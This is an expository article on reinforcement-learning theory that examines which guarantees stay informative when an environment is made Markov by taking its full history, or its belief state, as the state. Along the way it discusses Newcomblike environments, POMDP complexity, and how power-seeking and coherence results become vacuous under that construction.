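# Making any environment Markov by enlarging the state: which reinforcement-learning guarantees keep their content

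## Environments, states and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. Much of its theory consists of theorems about Markov decision processes, which are environments where the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present situation and the agent's next action, not on how the agent got there. Few real environments appear to fit this description, but a standard way to make almost any of them fit is to include a record of the whole past in the "present situation". The theorems then formally apply, but whether they are still informative varies from one family of theorems to the next.

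### The loop and its quantities

At each time step, the environment produces an observation and a reward, which is a single number, and the agent then chooses an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's own motors and sensors and, for any agent, the calculation of the reward.

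The history at time $t$ is the full record up to that point:

$$h_t = o_1 r_1 a_1\, o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots o_t r_t$$

where $o$, $r$ and $a$ stand for observations, rewards and actions. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, describes an environment as nothing more than a rule $P(o_{t+1} r_{t+1} \mid h_t a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward after the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$. Hutter takes the sets of actions, observations and rewards to be finite, puts rewards between 0 and 1, and assumes nothing else. An environment of this kind may react today to something the agent did a thousand steps ago.

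This very permissive starting point has gained support recently. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) recommends it for agents that never stop learning. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) adopts it for systems already in use, such as a recommender whose suggestions gradually change its users' tastes.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history, and it may pick an action outright or only set the probability of each. To compare policies one needs a single number for a long run of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted return:

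$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the return is between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving 1 at every step forever. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this maximum is 10. A theorem about returns is useful only if it gives a tighter bound than this range already does.

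The optimal action value $Q^*(h,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(h,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid h_t = h,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows policy $\pi$ after that first action. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would not need to look further ahead, because it could take the available action with the highest value.

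### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and one function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the next reward $r$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The defining condition is that nothing earlier makes a difference:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s',\, r_{t+1}=r \mid \text{the whole past},\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a) = p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

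This has to hold for every possible past. Most authors, including Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, also require stationarity, meaning that $p$ stays the same over time.

If two histories end in the same state, they have the same prospects, so $Q^*$ no longer needs the history as its argument. The state will do. It then satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

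$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a') \,\right]$$

The left side is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The right side sums over every next state $s'$ and reward $r$ that could follow, weighting each pair by its probability. The bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state, which is multiplied by $\gamma$ once because it comes one step later.

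Since $Q^*$ appears on both sides, this is a system with one equation and one unknown for each state-action pair. In a finite MDP it has exactly one solution. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto say that solving it directly requires accurate knowledge of $p$, enough computing power, and states that are Markov. Backgammon meets the first and last requirements, but it has about $10^{20}$ states, and they estimate that solving its equations would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. So a problem can be Markov and still be far too large to solve this way, which will matter a good deal once the state contains the past.

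### The same door, described twice

Sutton and Barto describe the Markov condition in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". Whether it holds depends on what the description of the world includes, so environments cannot be sorted into Markov and non-Markov without specifying their states.

Suppose an agent faces a door with a button beside it. At each step the agent either presses the button or waits. The door opens and the agent receives a reward of 1 if and only if the agent presses on this step and also pressed on the previous one. The door then closes before the next press takes effect. After each step the agent sees whether the door opened. A new agent starts as if it had just waited.

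Suppose the description includes only what the agent sees and does now. The door has stayed shut, and the agent presses. The door will certainly open if the agent's previous action was a press, and certainly won't if it was a wait. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general test for such cases. The Markov property fails if two pasts share the current state and action but give different probabilities for what comes next. Here the probabilities of the door opening are 1 and 0, the largest possible difference, so the description is not Markov.

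Now let the state be the previous action. Together with the present action it covers the last two choices, and these settle everything. The result is an MDP with two states, small enough to solve by hand. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

| State (previous action) | Present action | Reward | Next state | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | press | 1 | press | 10 |
| press | wait | 0 | wait | 8.1 |
| wait | press | 0 | press | 9 |
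| wait | wait | 0 | wait | 8.1 |

The Bellman equation explains the values in each row. Pressing after a wait gives no immediate reward and leads to a state whose best action is worth 10, so its value is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. An agent that remembers only "the door stayed shut" has to assign a single value to pressing, although the true value is sometimes 9 and sometimes 10.

The door's mechanism is the same in both cases, but it is Markov only when the state is the last two presses rather than the current press alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical example, a robot that receives a single camera image. The robot can have different velocities in two identical images, and then the same motor command leads to different places. Adding recent images or an estimate of velocity to the state may supply the missing information.

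Once engineers have settled what the agent receives, whether that input is a Markov state depends on the world, so Szepesvári treats the Markov property as a property of the system. He also requires it to hold for every way of choosing actions based on the past. An agent that never presses sees a door that never opens, and its data look Markov, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the current observation is all one needs to know.

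Alex Turner makes a similar point in *MDPs are not subjective*, using the video game Pac-Man. To model the game-over screen as an astronomical number of different end states is to claim that the agent's input distinguishes them, which is false for the actual game. Designers can therefore choose how to describe an environment, but the description they choose determines what follows from it.

Sometimes no single observation gives the agent the missing information. The usual model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP with a hidden state and a probability for each observation in each hidden state. For the door, the hidden state could be the positions of the door and of a latch inside the wall. One press releases the latch halfway and a wait resets it, but the agent sees only the door. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov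 Property*, use a grid of 14 by 14 squares. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch and the direction it is facing, so many positions can produce the same view.

Gazi and colleagues point out that a POMDP can look to the agent as if its rules depended on the distant past, or even changed over time, although the hidden process is Markov and stationary. They also mention the universal remedy of taking the entire history as the state.

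### Guarantees and how they become empty

A guarantee in reinforcement learning is a statement that an algorithm will achieve a certain result if the environment meets certain conditions. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives a simple example. If an agent follows a fixed policy and keeps, for each state, an average of the returns that followed it, the average converges to the state's true value as the number of visits to that state goes to infinity. The guarantee doesn't cover states that the agent visits only finitely many times.

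The Markov condition is seldom the only one a guarantee assumes, and often another is more demanding. *General agents contain world models* (2025) is typical in assuming an environment that is Markov, finite, stationary and communicating. "Communicating" means that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out an environment where it can break the button for good. Bowling and Elelimy direct their criticism of the field's foundations mainly at these other conditions, and they do not think that switching to POMDPs would answer it. That seems right, and it suggests checking the other conditions when someone enlarges the state, because the new description may satisfy the Markov condition and break one of them. The theorem would still be true, since a false premise does not refute a conditional, but it may no longer guarantee anything. This can happen in three ways.

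Its conditions may be impossible to meet. The theorem about averages tells an agent nothing if no state ever occurs twice.

A guarantee's bound may be no tighter than what was already known. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, even the worst policy comes within 50 of the best possible return, because no two returns differ by more than 10. Whether a bound is informative can also depend on how long the agent runs. Regret is the reward a learning agent loses compared with a reference policy over the same time, and over $T$ steps with such rewards it cannot exceed $T$. A regret bound of $1000\sqrt{T}$ is therefore uninformative for the first million steps and informative after that. Because a bound that is informative in the limit may be uninformative for any run that is feasible in practice, one has to check it with actual numbers.

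A guarantee may also lack content because its conclusion is true of every agent. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI, his theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, is Pareto optimal. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including policies nobody would want. Coherence, the requirement that an agent act as if it were maximising some utility function, has a similar problem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any observed behaviour meets this requirement, because a utility function may rank that exact history above all others.

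A theorem about safety can become empty in this last way when the quantity it is about is the same in every state. Turner's results on power-seeking describe conditions under which optimal policies tend to keep options open. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes an objection to these results. Suppose a student writes up every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the text of the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, and the graph of states becomes a tree that branches in the same way everywhere. Every state therefore has equal power, so "the agent does not move to a state of greater power" is true of any agent, harmless or dangerous.

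## How recording the past makes any environment Markov, and where that fails

The student's blog works as an objection because it records everything the student does without affecting anything. An agent's history is already a record of this kind, and using it as the state turns almost any environment into an MDP.

### The history MDP

Start from Hutter's rule for an environment, $P(o' r' \mid h a)$. The states of the new MDP are all the possible histories. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $h$ and then receives $o'$ and $r'$, the next state is the old history with these three items added at the end. Its probability comes straight from the environment's rule:

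$$p(h', r' \mid h, a) = \begin{cases} P(o' r' \mid h a) & \text{if } h' = h\,a\,o'\,r' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly the same rule, but leaves rewards out of the history and uses the expected reward instead. The zero means that new steps can be added to a history but past steps cannot be changed, so an agent that has pressed the button can never reach a history in which it waited at that step.

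The proof that this is an MDP takes a few lines. The earlier states are the shorter histories with which $h$ begins, and the earlier actions are entries in $h$. Anyone who knows $h$ therefore knows all of them already, and conditioning on them a second time adds nothing:

$$\Pr(h', r' \mid h_1, a_1, \dots, h_t = h, a_t = a) = \Pr(h', r' \mid h_t = h, a_t = a) = p(h', r' \mid h, a)$$

The agent's policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the condition holds for every policy. The new MDP is also stationary, even if the environment's rules change on a schedule (for example, a door stops working after the thousandth step), because the length of $h$ gives the time.

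The proof requires nothing of the environment except that the rule $P$ exists, so we learn almost nothing about an environment by calling it "Markov in its history."

The record does have to include the agent's own actions. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, point out that without them the resulting probabilities depend on the policy, even if the policy is fixed and deterministic and the agent could work out its past actions from its past observations. In the previous section's example, the door is shut after one step whether the agent pressed or waited. Suppose the agent recorded only "shut" and now presses regardless of what it did before. The door then opens with whatever probability the agent's policy gave to pressing on the first step, which could be 0.3 or 0.9. If the record includes the first action, the probability is 0 or 1 under either policy.

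### Trees and action logs

Every step makes the history longer, so the agent never returns to a state it has left. Each history also has exactly one predecessor, the same history without its last action, observation and reward. The state graph is therefore a tree that starts from the first observation and branches at every step.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. If there are two actions and two possible observations, and the observation determines the reward, each history has four possible successors. After $t$ steps there are $4^t$ histories, or about 1.1 trillion at $t = 20$.

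Unrolling applies this construction to an environment that was an MDP to begin with, by replacing each state with the history that led to it. A lighter version keeps the old state $s$ and adds only a log $\ell$ of the actions so far. The transition probabilities carry over unchanged:

$$p\big((s', \ell a), r \mid (s, \ell), a\big) = p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

The log has no influence on anything. Every policy from the old MDP is still available and earns the same rewards, and the door's action values stay as they were. Only the number of states has changed:

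| Steps taken | Door, state = previous action | Door, with an action log | Full histories, two actions and two observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, the action log determines everything else that has happened, so adding it to the state produces a tree with one branch per action. In a stochastic environment, the result may not be a tree, because two runs with the same actions can pass through different states and then reach the same one, which gives that enlarged state two predecessors. Even then, no enlarged state recurs, because the log gets longer at every step.

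Control theorists have long used such logs. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) describes a "standard form" due to Hans Witsenhausen, in which the state consists of the outcomes of all chance events, drawn in advance, and the list of actions so far. The log is useful there because, together with the chance outcomes, it determines everything that has happened.

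### Belief states

For a POMDP there is a more economical construction. Instead of the whole history, the agent keeps a belief state, which assigns each hidden state its probability given the history. Nguyen (2021), in *Converting POMDPs into MDPs Using History Representation*, derives the update line by line from Bayes' rule. If the current belief is $b$, and the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o'$, the new belief is

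$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o' \mid b, a)}$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between hidden states, and $O$ gives the probability of each observation. The sum is the predicted probability that the hidden state is now $s'$, and the factor in front weights that prediction by how likely the agent's observation is in $s'$. Dividing by the total of the numerators over all $s'$ makes the beliefs add up to 1.

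Suppose the latch behind the door sometimes sticks. A press on a locked latch releases it with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it locked. A press on a released latch opens the door and leaves the latch released, while a wait always locks it. There is also an unreliable indicator light, which comes on with probability 0.9 if the latch is released after the step and with probability 0.2 if it is locked. The agent knows that the latch is locked, and it presses. The door stays shut either way, but the light comes on:

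| Latch after the press | Predicted probability | Probability of the light | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| released | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.76 ≈ 0.947 |
| locked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 0.053 |

If the light had stayed off, the products would have been 0.08 and 0.16, and the agent would have assigned probability 1/3 to the latch being released.

We can see from the same numbers why the belief is a Markov state. From the starting belief, a press leads to a belief of 0.947 with probability 0.76 and to a belief of 1/3 with probability 0.24. Calculating this requires only the current belief, the action and the model, and nothing else from the history. The expected reward of a second press is the current belief that the latch is released. Kara and Yüksel give the general form of this "belief MDP", whose states are probability distributions and whose actions are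 the original ones.

Belief states can recur even though histories cannot. In this example a wait always locks the latch, so every history that ends in a wait gives the same belief. The agent must know $T$ and $O$ to compute its belief, so Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, regard the belief state as unavailable to an agent that learns without a model. Even two hidden states also allow a continuum of beliefs, which makes planning computationally demanding.

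Subramanian and colleagues trace the belief-state reformulation to a 1965 work by Karl Johan Åström. Lecture slides by Subramanian and Mahajan (2019) also credit a paper by Striebel from the same year. In 1973, Smallwood and Sondik published what Sinha and Mahajan call the earliest efficient algorithm for solving the resulting MDP. The algorithm uses the fact that the optimal value over a finite number of steps is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief.

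Both constructions leave open what a state should be. Witsenhausen (1976), in *Some Remarks on the Concept of State*, starts from a system with no states, only a sequence of inputs and functions that give the outputs. Mahajan (2020), who traces the idea through Witsenhausen back to a 1958 paper by Nerode, explains how to recover states from such a description when the system is deterministic. Two input histories are equivalent if every possible sequence of future inputs would produce the same outputs after both, and a state is a class of equivalent histories. The original door has two classes, histories that end in a press and histories that end in a wait, and these are the two states of the small MDP. The history MDP instead keeps every distinction between histories, including those that no longer affect future outputs.

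### When the environment responds to the policy

The history MDP is defined only if the past and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next observation and reward, $P(o' r' \mid h a)$. In some environments, what comes next also depends on the agent's policy, including the probabilities of actions it did not take.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

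Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turn this into a repeated decision. Let $p$ be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. In each round the opaque box contains 10 with probability $p$ and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box always contains 5. One box is then worth $10p$ on average and both are worth $10p + 5$. The policy as a whole earns

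$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. Yet the best policy is always to take one box.

A longer record does not help here. Two agents can have identical histories and take the same action, and still face different odds because their policies differ. So $P(o' r' \mid h a)$ has no single value. The probabilities that one particular agent faces do form an MDP, but the optimal policy for that MDP can do badly in the actual environment. For an agent that always takes one box, the MDP gives a reward of 10 for taking one box and 15 for taking both, so its optimal policy is to take both. An agent that adopted this policy would earn 5.

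Recording the history can account for a predictor that judges the agent by its past actions, because the history contains those actions. Bell and colleagues also note that an ordinary MDP is enough if the predictor guesses the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, since taking one box then makes a full box more likely. The history cannot account for a predictor that has read the agent's source code or watched other copies of it. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which human drivers may cut off more often once they know that this type of car is cautious. An individual car's history need not contain the encounters that gave the type its reputation.

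### What value-based learners do in such environments

Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Q-learning, which adjusts its estimate for an action after each reward, is the best-known method of this kind. Their main theorem assumes that, in the limit, the agent chooses only actions with the highest estimates, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. Any policy the agent converges to is then "ratifiable", at least in the states it visits infinitely often, meaning that every action the policy takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy.

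In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. Suppose an agent starts by taking one box with probability $p = 0.5$. It finds that one box yields 5 on average and both yield 10, so it takes both more often. As $p$ falls, the two averages fall, but the gap between them remains 5, so the agent keeps lowering $p$ until it reaches 0. Each adjustment is correct given the policy at the time but reduces the agent's income, which drops from 7.5 per round to 5.

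The Bellman optimality equation also fails. It requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of the best action under that policy, but here the first is 10 and the second is 15.

The theorem depends on continued exploration. If the estimates must be accurate only for actions the agent takes infinitely often, the remaining requirement is that all actions the policy still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this requirement, including taking one box. So an agent that stopped exploring early enough could settle on the best policy, though only by luck.

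A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the environment's probabilities only slightly. But the agent may never converge to one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death, who can predict its policy, has chosen the same one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An agent that always favours one action, and explores the other less and less often, cannot converge to this policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which, under mild conditions, a learner's policy almost surely never converges.

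Ordinary learning can still succeed when the environment depends on the policy. In a variant of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy chooses one city with probability 2/3, and this policy is also optimal. In simulations, agents that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably learned it. But the history MDP was supposed to provide a guarantee for every environment, and Newcomb's problem is a counterexample.

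### Putting the policy into the state

Adding the policy to the state, alongside the history, restores the Markov property, because the odds then depend only on the state and the action. But the usual method of solving an MDP still gives the same bad advice, because it compares different actions in the same state. In the state "my policy is to take one box", it compares 10 for one box with 15 for both, and recommends both. An agent that follows this recommendation doesn't have the policy recorded in that state. The recommendation is the same in every state, and the only state consistent with following it is the one where the agent earns 5.

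It works better to have the agent choose the policy. In each round the agent picks $p$, the environment responds to $p$, and a random draw with that probability determines the action. The expected reward is $5 + 5p$, so the best choice is $p = 1$. This is an ordinary decision problem again, provided the agent acts on the draw without reconsidering. Witsenhausen's standard form already had this structure, since the choice at each step is a decision rule instead of a single action.

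Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that works this way, computing the expected value of each policy in a finite set and selecting the best. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box, 10 or nothing in the opaque box, and a predictor with accuracy $\alpha$. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 therefore gains an expected $10(2\alpha - 1)$ from the opaque box and loses 1 from the transparent one, so one-boxing is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy both above and below this threshold. The test shows that choosing among policies gives the right answer when the agent is given the payoffs and the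 predictor's accuracy, but not how an agent would learn them.

Recording the history makes the number of policies grow very quickly. With two actions and two observations, a policy for three successive choices has to cover $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ histories, so there are $2^{21}$ deterministic policies, or about two million. A fourth choice raises the number of histories to 85 and the number of policies to about $4 \times 10^{25}$. Considering only what the policy does at the present moment would save effort, but this doesn't always work. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent to see what it would do in other circumstances. One of them checks at every step how the agent would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero, so the current reward can depend on what the policy prescribes for a history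 that never happened. Bell and colleagues mention recent attempts to learn a function that predicts the reward of a whole policy. In principle this avoids the failures they describe, but they consider its practicality an open question.

### Agents that are part of their environment

The history MDP also assumes that the agent can read its own state. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, call this the fundamental assumption of classical control theory: a single controller makes all the decisions and remembers everything it has seen and done. They add that many modern systems violate it because several controllers with different information share the decisions. Teneketzis describes networks and databases where even the order of the actions may depend on the controllers' decision rules. When it does, one cannot say in advance which events belong to the history at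 a given step.

A single agent can fail to meet the assumption too. A physical agent keeps its record in memory, which can fill up or fail, and other processes may overwrite it. The environment is still Markov in the full history, but the agent can no longer act on that history, so theorems about the best policy describe a policy it cannot follow.

Suppose the door opened whenever the present action differed from the previous one. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn 1 at every step. Without that memory, and with no observation that reveals the last action, an agent that always presses or always waits earns nothing after the first step, while one that tosses a coin earns 0.5 per step on average. Sinha and Mahajan explain that an agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise, so losing its memory changes both how much the agent can earn and what kind of policy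 is best.

One can try to handle imperfect memory by treating the memory as part of the environment, so that reading from it gives an observation and writing to it is an action. This is a reasonable way to model a failing disk, but it does not help if the environment responds to how the agent computes. Two programs with the same history may take the same action but differ in their code or running time, and a predictor that inspects the hardware may treat them differently. The history then does not determine the probabilities of what happens next, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues leave imperfect memory for future work and remark that the problems it raises are closely related to Newcomb's.

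Aryal and colleagues raise a further difficulty about what an agent can know. The real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so they expect that no set of hypotheses an agent could compute with will include a complete description of the world. The rule $P$ could still exist, so an agent might face a well-defined history MDP that it cannot represent exactly.

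## Optimal behaviour when the state is the whole history

If the rule $P$ exists and the agent can read its own record, the history MDP is a well-defined decision problem, and most of the theory's guarantees about optimal behaviour still hold. But using the whole history as the state changes how much work it takes to find that behaviour and how much we learn about an agent from knowing that it behaves optimally.

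### Existence, and equations that never close

An optimal policy still exists in Hutter's general setting, and it can be deterministic. After any history there are finitely many actions, so at least one has the highest $Q^*$. Randomising gives a weighted average of the actions' values, which cannot exceed the largest value.

The Bellman optimality equation also has a version for histories, with $h' = h\,a\,o'\,r'$:

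$$Q^*(h,a) = \sum_{o',\,r'} P(o' r' \mid h a)\left[\, r' + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h', a') \,\right]$$

The Bellman optimality equation for action values over histories has exactly one bounded solution. Suppose there were two, and let $\delta$ be the supremum of the gap between them over all histories and actions. Both solutions contain the same rewards, so they can differ only in the discounted term. That term differs by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions. So $\delta \le \gamma\delta$, and since $\gamma$ is less than 1 and $\delta$ is finite, $\delta$ must be 0.

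Hutter remarks that these are nevertheless not self-consistency equations, unlike the ones for states. In the door's small MDP, pressing after a press leads back to the same state, so that state's value $x$ satisfies $x = 1 + 0.9x$, which gives $x = 10$. Over histories, each press leads to a longer history, so the value of a history depends on the values of longer ones and never appears on both sides of its equation.

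The solution must be required to be bounded because the equations also have unbounded, false solutions. Adding $1/\gamma^t$ to every true value at step $t$ raises both sides of each equation by the same amount, since $\gamma \times 1/\gamma^{t+1} = 1/\gamma^t$, so every equation still holds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this false solution is wrong by about 1.1 at the first step and by 194 at the fiftieth. The equations alone don't rule it out, but we can reject it because no return exceeds 10. A finite MDP has no such false solutions, since a finite table of values is always bounded.

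For finite MDPs, the classical theorem guarantees slightly more: an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This is very informative for the door, because only four deterministic policies depend only on the previous action, and one of them is as good as any strategy. When the state is the whole history, every policy depends only on the current state, so this half of the theorem is vacuous.

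### What it costs to lose repeated states

One can solve the door's MDP by starting with a guess of 0 for every value and repeatedly feeding the current guesses into the right side of the Bellman equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9. The error starts at 10 or less, so 44 sweeps bring it below 0.1. Each sweep updates four state-action pairs, so this takes 176 small calculations.

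If the action log is added to the state, a search 44 steps ahead from the start covers $2^{44}$ action sequences, about 18 trillion. All the sequences that end in a press have the same prospects, but each leads to a different state, so a method that relies on the given states must evaluate each one separately. Dynamic programming, which stores the values of states and uses them to compute others, is efficient only when different paths lead to the same state.

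Michael Cohen, who works on AI safety, has argued that this saving is most of the benefit of finite MDPs. An agent that stores the value of a state need not plan again from that state, whereas an agent that searches naively through a model of the world may evaluate the same continuation many times. Cohen grants that storing values is useful, but he expects a really capable agent to avoid examining most plans even once, so avoiding repeated evaluation would be a minor part of its success. Such an agent might use a neural network that estimates values well in situations the agent has never encountered, and its success would then come mostly from the network. Cohen therefore considers the whole history a natural choice of state for safety research, though he does not claim that finite MDPs do any harm.

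Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that finite MDPs are a good starting point because theorems about them are easier to prove. Some of the algorithms and proof techniques carry over to continuous state spaces, which cover far more environments. She also suggested combining finite-MDP methods with an algorithm that learns a map from histories to a small set of states. The map need not preserve the environment's dynamics exactly if the algorithm can work with approximate models.

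In the door example, the saving seems more important than Cohen implies, since a problem that takes 176 calculations can be solved and one that takes 18 trillion may not be. But the saving exists only because someone noticed that two states are enough. Kosoy's second suggestion amounts to having the agent discover this itself, and whether it can is an empirical and mathematical question that the history MDP leaves open. Planning on the history also has a practical limit. As Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) point out in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, an agent with bounded memory and bounded computation per step cannot keep reprocessing a record that grows forever.

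### Planning with beliefs

Using belief states in a POMDP does not restore the saving from revisiting states. Belief states can recur, but planning then requires a value for every belief on a continuum.

When the number of remaining steps is finite, this is possible because the value function is piecewise linear, a property Smallwood and Sondik exploited. A conditional plan specifies a first action and then, for each observation, what to do next. The expected reward of a fixed plan is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The agent picks the best plan at its current belief, so the optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions.

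Let $G_t$ be the set of plans for $t$ steps. A plan for $t+1$ steps consists of a first action and one $t$-step plan for each possible observation, so

$$|G_{t+1}| = |A|\,|G_t|^{|O|}$$

With two actions and two observations, there are 1, 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 deterministic policies for zero to four steps, and more than two billion for five.

Planners prune this set by discarding every plan that is not the best at any belief, which sometimes removes nearly all of them. With the sticking latch, pressing is better than waiting whatever the indicator light shows, so only one plan survives at each length. If $b$ is the believed probability that the latch is released, the surviving plan is worth $b$ with one step left and $0.72 + 1.18b$ with two.

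No pruning method is likely to work so well in general. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs whose horizon is finite and at most polynomial in the size of the problem's description. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time, a class that includes all NP-complete problems. For fully observed MDPs, they showed that the task is P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time, whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with average cost.

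These two results are consistent even though the history MDP of a POMDP is fully observed, because the second result's polynomial bound is in the number of states. A POMDP with a one-page description has exponentially many histories, each of which is a state of the history MDP, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential. The efficiency guarantee for MDPs therefore remains true of the history MDP but is no longer useful.

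The first result puts no restriction on how the policy is written down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with a short description, again for a finite number of steps. Finding the best such policy is NP^PP-complete. The class NP^PP is contained in PSPACE but is believed to be far beyond polynomial time. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard (PP-complete).

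With an infinite horizon, the problem is no longer computable. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP and threshold, whether some policy has a value above the threshold. The result covers discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward, and the goal of staying out of certain states. The proof starts from the known undecidable problem of whether a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string of symbols and changes state at random, accepts some string with probability above a threshold. An agent that must choose a string of actions with little or no feedback faces much the same problem.

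With discounting, one can approximate the optimal value as closely as one likes by planning far enough ahead, because the rewards remaining after $n$ steps are worth at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. A long enough calculation will therefore show whether the optimal value is above or below a given threshold, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case the calculation never settles the matter. So although every such POMDP has an optimal discounted policy, it may be impossible to decide whether that policy's value exceeds a given number. For undiscounted objectives, even the approximate versions of the problem are undecidable.

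### Every policy is optimal for something

So far the reward has been part of the environment. People who study agents often instead infer, from an agent's behaviour, a reward or utility it might be maximising. When the state is the whole history, they can always find one.

Take any deterministic policy $\pi$ over histories, leave the probabilities of observations as they are, and define a new reward:

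$$R_\pi(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ receives 1 at every step, which is the most anyone can receive. An agent that departs from $\pi$ loses 1 immediately and can do no better than 1 per step afterwards. Therefore

$$Q^*(h,\pi(h)) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q^*(h,a) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \ \text{ for every other action } a$$

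With $\gamma = 0.9$ these are 10 and 9. The action that $\pi$ prescribes is strictly better than any other after every history, so $\pi$ is the only policy that is optimal everywhere.

The proof has two limits. A policy that randomises can be optimal, for example when every reward is 0, but it can't be the only optimal policy, because each action it might take must then be equally good. If the interaction can end, an agent might depart from $\pi$ to prolong it and collect more reward later. Setting every reward after the first departure to 0 fixes this.

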